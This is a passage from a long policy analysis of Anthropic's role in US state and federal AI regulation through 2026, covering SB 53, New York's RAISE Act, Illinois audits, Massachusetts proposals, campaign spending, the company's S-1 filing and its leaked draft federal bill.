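Amodei's own account gives the endorsement even less weight. In December 2026 he answered critics in a long post on X. *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the post in Chinese. He denied that Anthropic had simply backed a watered-down law. He said Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft that became one of the sources for SB 53, but the bill's authors had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was at least neutral. If he is right, Anthropic's support was not enough to pass the bill, and its strictness was limited by what a less willing company would accept. Anthropic's draft may have mattered more than its endorsement, but Amodei did not say what the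 draft contained or how much of it survived.

### Whether the law requires anything new

Statements from SB 53's supporters back the view that it changes little. Anthropic said in its endorsement that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. The Secure AI Project told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". On 19 December 2025 Anthropic published the safety plan that the law would soon require. *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to do so. Anthropic described much of the plan as an evolution of practices it had followed for years.

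Anthropic replies that the law stops companies from "quietly" abandoning these practices when their models become more capable or competition gets tougher. A developer can still openly weaken its safety plan at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No official can reject the change. But the developer can't stop publishing a plan, or publish one and ignore it. These rules constrain developers, though a company willing to take some criticism can get round most of them.

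Anthropic also limited how much of its own policy the state can enforce. It put its legal commitments in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. California can fine Anthropic for breaking the Framework. To fine it for breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy, the state would have to show that Anthropic had made a false or misleading statement. There is a good argument for separating the two, because a company that risks a fine for every promise will make fewer promises. The Framework is also fairly broad, covering cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control and the security of model weights. But the law does not stop Anthropic from dropping commitments it left out of the Framework.

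SB 53 probably affects developers more if they were less open before it passed. The legislature found that some developers were not publishing consistent or sufficient information, and these companies now have to. The law also created some requirements that a company can't easily impose on itself, such as confidential reports to a state office and whistleblower protections that employees can enforce in court.

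The public can't yet see how well SB 53 worked in 2026. California keeps incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblower complaints out of its public records, and the first anonymised summaries from the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General are not due until January 2027. There is a small sign that officials read Anthropic's disclosures. In its October 2026 filing for its stock market listing, which Lansing quotes, Anthropic told investors that regilators have used its disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny. The quoted sentence includes no example, and the disclosures may have had nothing to do with SB 53.

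### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the bill. He thought some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear, and that the state might act against a developer without giving it a chance to correct a faulty safety plan. He also saw a risk to smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that he had designed it to exclude them.

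Some AI safety advocates were angry because the bill had incorporated much of their feedback. One accused Anthropic of misrepresenting the bill and urged employees who were making the company's models more capable to stop. The accusation is strongest on the point about small companies. Clark's complaint about unclear definitions was an ordinary drafting concern, much like those in Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, but he raised it after both houses had passed the bill. New York governors often negotiate changes at that stage, so the criticism could still help opponents weaken the bill.

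Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York first passed a requirement for independent audits, then removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. WIRED counts Anthropic among the supporters of the law, which much of Silicon Valley fought. Anthropic probably disliked the June version and accepted the later one. It is unclear how much the company contributed to the changes.

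### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the California and New York laws. The main addition, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance.

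The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. That is a long delay given that Anthropic expects transformative AI by about then.

Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic had played a key part in winning the strongest law in the country. Illinois has the strictest of the three laws, and some independent evidence supports Anthropic's part in it. The Daily Herald reported that legislators amended the bill to address the concerns of Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors would protect confidential information. This is better evidence of influence than the endorsement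 of SB 53, because Anthropic helped change the text while the legislature was still writing it. The confidentiality changes served developers, but clear rules on who may audit and what they must examine could also make the audits harder to evade.

According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI joined the fierce industry campaign against the bill. That fits Amodei's view that a bill needs at least one other large company to stay neutral, but it also makes Anthropic's influence hard to separate from OpenAI's.

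The audits also test only whether a company keeps its own promises and makes the disclosures the law requires, so a developer with a weak plan can pass. Anthropic had proposed a similar approach for SB 1047.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans in the three laws and in bills in states such as Michigan and Massachusetts. If Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the company deserves some credit for the laws modeled on it. But a shared model can also make stricter laws harder to pass. OpenAI now argues against a stricter bill in Massachusetts by asking states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law.

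### Bills in five other states

Amodei also wrote that SB 53's passage had allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He did not name the bills. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the frontier AI laws that states had enacted by October and covered only California, New York and Illinois. Amodei's statement is the only evidence for the claim about Florida, Tennessee and Louisiana.

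The relevant Utah bill appears to be HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), introduced by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It was broader than SB 53 because it also required plans to protect children, but its additions had less to do with catastrophic risk. The newsletter Model Republic called its approach "light-touch".

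The White House opposed HB 286 anyway. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the administration called the bill "unfixable", even though Trump's executive order two months earlier had suggested that state laws on children's safety would escape preemption. A week after the White House wrote to legislators, Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, said that states must have a role in regulating AI. A committee had passed the bill unanimously, but BillTrack50 shows that on 6 March the Utah House filed it among the bills that had not passed. The episode somewhat supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic's work in the states contributed to the administration's hostility, though the White House had older complaints about the company.

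Massachusetts offers much better support for his account. In July 2026 the state Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. Large developers would have to let independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of their models at least every 120 days, and the findings would become public. Ryan (2026) explains in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the evaluators would judge how dangerous a model is without relying on the developer's own guidelines. They would look for risks of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, or of causing at least $1 billion in property damage. The state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

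Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Its support put it at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting were no longer enough for the most powerful systems.

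OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared the Illinois audits to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI argued that the reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. Since the state couldn't use a bad result to stop development, the delay would have to come from the work of the review or from a company's reluctance to release a model with a bad public report, which is arguably what the reviews are meant to cause.

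Beale (2026) reported that Anthropic employees also donated over $64,000 to Massachusetts state campaigns while legislators were considering the rules.

The proposal may still fail. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the Massachusetts House voted 148 to 2 for a version of the economic development bill that has no rules on frontier AI. Three members of each chamber have been negotiating since 30 July. On 3 December the House's budget chair said they might not finish all 12 bills then in negotiation, although his Senate counterpart was optimistic. The session ends on 5 January 2027, and the legislature discards unfinished bills.

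## Campaign money and the charge of regulatory capture, October 2025 to November 2026

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of promoting such laws for its own benefit. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

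Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who ran its policy work. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark had shared an essay in which he wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature". Clark's practical advice in the essay was mild. He wrote that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns.

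Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer reply, in which he wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and listed Anthropic's work with federal agencies, as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted startups and that Anthropic did a lot of business with them.

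Most of this was reassurance. Only the part about startups answered the accusation, and it was a good answer for SB 53. Sacks had also exaggerated Anthropic's role, since most of the state AI laws of 2025 dealt with issues like health care and elections. He would have had a stronger case if he had cited Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, which helped protect every state AI law, including those that do burden startups. But the Senate would very probably have rejected the moratorium anyway.

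### How regulation could favour Anthropic

James Lewis, a former American diplomat, gave the New York Post a simple version of the capture argument: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress also suspect AI companies of using safety to control the market. But regulation also hinders the company that asks for it, so the argument works only if a rule hinders Anthropic's rivals more than it hinders Anthropic.

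Fixed costs are the most familiar way this happens. Writing a safety plan and hiring an auditor cost roughly the same whatever a company earns. If they cost $10 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold above which SB 53's main duties apply, would spend 2 percent of its revenue on them. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, $10 million would be about 0.015 percent of its annual revenue.

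SB 53's size thresholds keep it from hurting startups, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually has no obligations under it. The law is hardest on a medium-sized developer that has just crossed the revenue threshold and wants to catch up with the leaders. There are few such developers, and all of them can already afford training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

A rule can also favour a company by requiring what it already does. Anthropic published a safety plan two years before SB 53 passed. But OpenAI and Google had plans too, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its largest competitors.

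The company does have a commercial reason to want everyone to disclose the same things. As Anthropic implied in the warning to investors that Lansing quotes, being open can subject a company to stricter requirements than "less transparent competitors" face. A disclosure law reduces that disadvantage. This helps Anthropic and hurts its rivals, but the public should want it too, because otherwise companies are penalized for being open. Anthropic's support for transparency laws is therefore weak evidence about its motives.

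The capture argument is stronger against rules that stop a model's release. In July 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls, so it can add safeguards later or withdraw a model. A developer that lets people download its model can do neither once they have copies, so it would probably have more trouble satisfying a regulator. Some of these developers are Anthropic's cheapest competitors. However, the difference matters for safety, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Blocking releases would also hurt whichever company had the most capable model, which has often been Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up.

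Anthropic benefits more clearly from export controls and a ban on distillation, but Sacks's accusation was about state laws, and the administration itself says it wants to deny China advanced chips.

Lansing suggests that Anthropic supports safety laws for the publicity and to look trustworthy to a suspicious public, a motive that doesn't require any rule to hurt a rival. She also thinks the company wants to keep control of regulation, and cites its draft federal bill. A company that mainly wanted publicity would favour laws that were easy to obey. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits that quite well, but its support for the much more demanding Massachusetts proposal doesn't.

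### The conflict with the executive branch

A company that wants to capture its regulators needs to stay on good terms with them, and Anthropic tried to do so for a few months after Sacks's post. Two days after Chhabra's Senate testimony in December 2025, Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties and discussed AI policy and export controls, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025).

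Anthropic's relationship with the government broke down in February 2026 over military use of Claude. The government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

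These events count against the claim that Anthropic had captured the federal government, but they are weaker evidence about why the company supports regulation. The dispute was about the terms on which the military could use Claude, and a company could have accepted or refused those terms whatever its view of AI safety laws. The district court's finding on free speech does suggest that the administration was also punishing Anthropic for its public statements.

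*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list of its disputes with Washington also includes a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the risk that the Commerce Department will bring back export restrictions on the company's models. Anthropic warned investors of "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel", but did not report that officials had taken any. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) found that the government had approved 219 skilled-worker visa beneficiaries for Anthropic since the 2021 fiscal year.

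The conflict damaged Anthropic's access to the White House but didn't end it. In September 2026 Trump mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel". The same month Amodei attended the president's summit of AI executives, and Lansing notes that the two men had a private dinner beforehand, where they reportedly discussed AI regulation. Nobody has published the details. Trump probably wouldn't have given that dinner to an advocacy group he had attacked so often, which supports the premise that building frontier AI gives a company access it would otherwise lack. But the access gave Anthropic little control over what the administration did, since the dispute over the supply-chain designation continued.

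### Forty million dollars for Public First Action

Anthropic also tried to influence who would make the rules. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit led by Republican and Democratic strategists. The nonprofit can campaign on policy and do some election work, and it has several affiliated political action committees (PACs), which raise and spend money on elections.

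Anthropic said it wanted the group to support transparency rules for frontier developers, export controls on chips, and regulation aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also wanted a federal framework, but opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The company denied that this was for its own benefit, writing that good policy would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

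The main group on the other side was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026 to elect supporters of lighter regulation to Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Much of its money came from an OpenAI executive and investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

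Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million on 21 July. It said the group could use both gifts only to educate the public and promote policies, not to influence the election of any candidate. The February announcement did not mention this limit.

The limit probably made little practical difference. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, of which Anthropic had supplied only the first $20 million. If the other donors set no conditions, the group could spend Anthropic's money on education and use the remaining $60 million or so for elections, including campaign advertisements, as far as the law allowed. Public First Action would have been a large organisation even without Anthropic's money, although that early gift may have encouraged others to give.

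In April, Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional PAC that can donate directly to candidates. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that the PAC planned to give to both parties. Employees fund it and can each contribute up to $5,000 a year.

### The New York primary and the midterms

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* that Public First Action planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties, and that one of the first was Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who had led the removal of the moratorium. The most expensive contest by far was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where a group that Anthropic funded supported Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who had written the RAISE Act, a bill that Clark had criticised.

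By 19 February, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First Action's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 supporting him, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides later spent much more. The Intercept analysed federal election filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

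Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, in June. Earle reports that groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Bores. If that figure and The Intercept's cover the same groups, the two sides spent similar amounts, so Bores didn't lose simply because he was heavily outspent. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". That may be true, but the supporters of regulation still lost the race they had spent most on, and other state legislators may have taken the attacks on Bores as a warning.

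Leading the Future became much more cautious after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) attributes the change of tactics to a backlash against AI in both parties.

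Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the November midterms lost, including the South Carolina candidate they had backed most heavily (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

Some of the larger figures combine AI money with cryptocurrency industry money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. Across the twelve races, these groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of this was probably crypto money, since The Intercept found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general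 election races by late October.

Anthropic can take little credit for the election result. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises voters' anger about data centres, an issue on which Anthropic is as vulnerable as its rivals. Republicans who lost in a good year for Democrats would often have lost whatever Public First did. The group's advertising may have reassured cautious candidates that they would have support if Leading the Future attacked them. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so the election has not yet produced any rules.

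### Lobbying in Washington

Anthropic's lobbying has grown quickly from a low level. It spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to public filings cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI spent $2.22 million, Microsoft about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

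Lobbying spending kept growing over the summer. The watchdog group POGO found in new disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). POGO must be counting more than Stan does, because its figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter and Stan's add up to only $4.4 million. Meta still spent the most of the large technology companies, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

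These totals don't measure how much Anthropic spends on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and most of those subjects concern their ordinary business. The gifts to Public First Action were more than eleven times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of the year, and they went to a group with a published safety agenda.

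Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation, given Public First Action's $80 million. If Anthropic's political spending has done any good, it has probably done so by making the contest less one-sided.

### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it needed to sell shares to the public. Companies must use this filing to warn investors about anything that might seriously harm the business, and Anthropic listed its own support for regulation as one such risk. It said it had backed, and expected to keep backing, rules that could raise its compliance costs, limit its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors".

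If the capture argument is right, the rules should slow competitors more than Anthropic. In the filing, Anthropic warns that the opposite could happen. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because lawyers write risk factors to cover every loss that an investor might later sue over, and a company risks very little by warning that regulation could hurt growth. Anthropic's statement that it will probably continue its advocacy is more useful evidence, since investors could hold it against the company if it had secretly decided to stop.

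The filing matches Anthropic's public statements more closely on regulation than on the danger of AI. It says that some people have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan thought its warnings might be the wildest that any company had given before a stock market listing. But Amodei has made a far more alarming statement, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic would slow development only if the whole industry did, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

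Anthropic warned in the filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident. This weakens the case for the policy it proposed in its July 2024 letter on SB 1047 and supports the letter's critics, who doubted that liability after a disaster could replace safety standards. It also supports the binding tests that the company now favours.

Once Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, outside shareholders may want it to stop supporting rules that reduce its profits. They will have little power to force this, because the seven co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose a majority of the board. But the founders' own wealth will depend partly on the share price, so they too will have a reason to avoid rules that slow the company down.

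## Anthropic's federal framework and its leaked draft bill, June to December 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require safety tests and give the government power to stop dangerous models, which went well beyond the transparency standard Amodei had proposed a year earlier. It then drafted a bill based on this request and showed it privately to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October. AI safety advocates attacked it, and some argued that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

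### Why transparency was no longer enough

Amodei gave his reasons in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he thought AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in that time. When most lawmakers still saw AI as something like the latest app, Anthropic and other advocates had asked for measures that would give early warning or keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip controls. He now wrote that these measures were not enough, but had "felt like all that was possible".

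By June, Amodei thought the evidence of danger had become undeniable. His clearest example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers can exploit such flaws as easily as defenders can fix them. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

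He proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The agency must approve a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Similarly, developers would have to put their models through tests and audits, and the government would block or reverse the release of any model that did not meet high safety standards. He added that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments would then need stricter rules.

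The Trump administration had already taken a smaller step by ordering security agencies to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models, though Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the executive order as formally voluntary. Amodei welcomed the order and asked for binding tests.

### The Advanced AI Framework

Anthropic (2026) published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, with the essay. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's. The spending test would also cover rich developers that have nothing to sell yet, whom SB 53 exempts from most of its duties.

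These companies would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. They would have to publish a safety plan and follow it, as in California. Every six months, they would also have to publish a report on the risk that remained after their safeguards, including from models that only their own staff used. An outsider who read the report should be able to reach much the same conclusion about the danger as someone with all the company's information.

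Each developer would have to start working with an independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it agreed with the company. This requirement goes further than the Illinois audits, which test only compliance.

Anthropic expected some developers to look for a lenient evaluator, a practice it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggested licensing evaluators and paying them from a common fund, so that none depended on one company's money.

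The security rules would require developers to protect their model weights and training systems from outsiders and their own staff. Developers would test their defences by trying to break in, and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident, as in California, but a theft of model weights would count even if nobody had been hurt.

Fines would rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue, but Anthropic named no percentage. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would be about $670 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

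The framework is least definite about blocking models. Anthropic offered several options that lawmakers could combine, and said they could begin with the lighter ones. In the main version, a government agency could act in any of four situations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
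- The developer's own risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to prevent abuse of this power. Congress could make the agency go to court for every remedy and stop it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. In an emergency, the agency might get a temporary block that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

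Anthropic argued that Congress should preempt state laws only if the federal regime was at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, Anthropic wanted Congress to override only state rules on the specific functions the federal regime had taken over, and courts to resolve any doubt in favour of the states. Companies that obeyed the federal rules would still be subject to state liability law.

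### The FRONTIER Act

Six days before Anthropic published its draft, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published theirs, called the Great American AI Act. The House draft was the one that proposed a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* also lists reporting duties, mandatory third-party audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that neither sponsor held a leadership post on the House committee responsible for the subject.

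Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat to support a bill with preemption. According to LawAI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to join him. That is better evidence of Anthropic's effect on Congress than anything in its lobbying record up to then. It supports the first premise of the offset argument, since an advocacy group could not have produced Mythos. But Anthropic influenced her by building a dangerous capability, which is what its critics object to. If a rival had announced a similar model some months later, Trahan would probably have made the same decision.

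In July the two introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act. It would require third-party evaluators to assess developers, let the government stop the deployment of risky models, and preempt some state laws. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A model used only by the developer's own staff would therefore not count as deployed.

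Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on the text in September, before the senators had published it.

### What the leaked draft would have done

Anthropic's draft also relied on independent evaluators. They would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet a set standard, and could certify themselves, as the journalist Shakeel Hashim explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026).

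An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then only ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and could not itself order the developer to do anything.

To win, Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that the model would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would need to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide everything "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, although judges often give some weight to an agency's expertise on technical questions. The court would also have to consider the harm a suspension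 would do to the developer, the model's users and the public.

The draft would bar every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. It would also override state laws on risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. States would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. They would also keep ordinary liability law, so victims could presumably still sue for damages after a disaster.

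Like SB 53, the draft required developers to publish safety plans and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents.

| | Advanced AI Framework, June | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party evaluation | Required | Required | Required |
| Who can be an evaluator | Government to publish standards and explore licensing | Standards or licensing requirements | Anyone who registers and self-certifies |
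| Who can block a model | An agency, either directly or through a court | The government | A federal judge, only if Commerce asks |
| Grounds for blocking | Significant catastrophic risk, or missing or inadequate evaluation | Risky models | Foreseeable and imminent risk above the harm threshold |
| State laws on frontier AI | Kept unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Overridden | Overridden |
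| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Lost only if Congress takes over that function | No special ban | Removed |
| Company security | Detailed rules | Weaker than the draft, according to Hashim | Good, according to Hashim |
| Automated AI research | One of the four risks to test for | Weaker than the draft, according to Hashim | Covered, but not grounds for blocking |

Hashim thought the draft was better than FRONTIER on security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. The draft may also have gone further because it let a judge block the use of a model as well as its release. A power to stop deployment would not affect automated research, which happens mostly inside the companies.

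The draft is much weaker than the framework on blocking models. The framework would let an agency act against a developer simply for releasing a model without a proper evaluation, but under the draft the government could not block that model until it had shown that disaster was imminent. The draft also reverses the burden of proof in Amodei's comparison with aircraft. A manufacturer has to convince the aviation agency that a new design is safe, whereas Commerce would have to convince a judge that a model was dangerous.

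### How the draft would handle a dangerous model

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March. An evaluator that the developer chose and paid begins its periodic assessment on 10 March. Within a week it finds a way round the safeguards that gets the model to guide a person with little training through making a contagious virus. The evaluator finishes the assessment on 31 March. The 72 hours it has to tell the Commerce Department start only then, so it could wait until 3 April.

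Commerce's lawyers then have to prove their case from the beginning. They can easily show that the danger involves a biological weapon and that a contagious virus could kill more than 50 people. They will have more trouble showing that the risk is imminent. Thousands of people have access to the model, but the government may not know of anyone who is trying to make a virus with it. Commerce will probably lose if the judge thinks "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, but it may win if the judge thinks it is enough that the model is dangerous and available now.

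The judge also hears from the developer, which has its own experts and knows far more about the model than the government does. The developer says a suspension would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, cut off hospitals that use the model and interrupt medical research. The draft requires the judge to consider these losses.

Until the judge rules, no other federal agency can suspend the model, and no state court can suspend it over the virus risk. A careful developer would withdraw the model voluntarily, but the law is needed for one that refuses. Under the emergency option in Anthropic's own framework, the government could have temporarily blocked the model soon after 3 April and argued about the block afterwards.

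The draft would be even less useful against a risk that is large but uncertain. Suppose experts think there is a 2 percent chance in the next two years that someone will use a model to cause a million deaths. That is 20,000 deaths on average, yet a judge could reasonably find that no particular attack is imminent.

### Whether the draft would make models harder to stop

Nathan Calvin, who explained the SB 1047 amendments for that bill's sponsors and is now general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". His most serious charge was that the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law.

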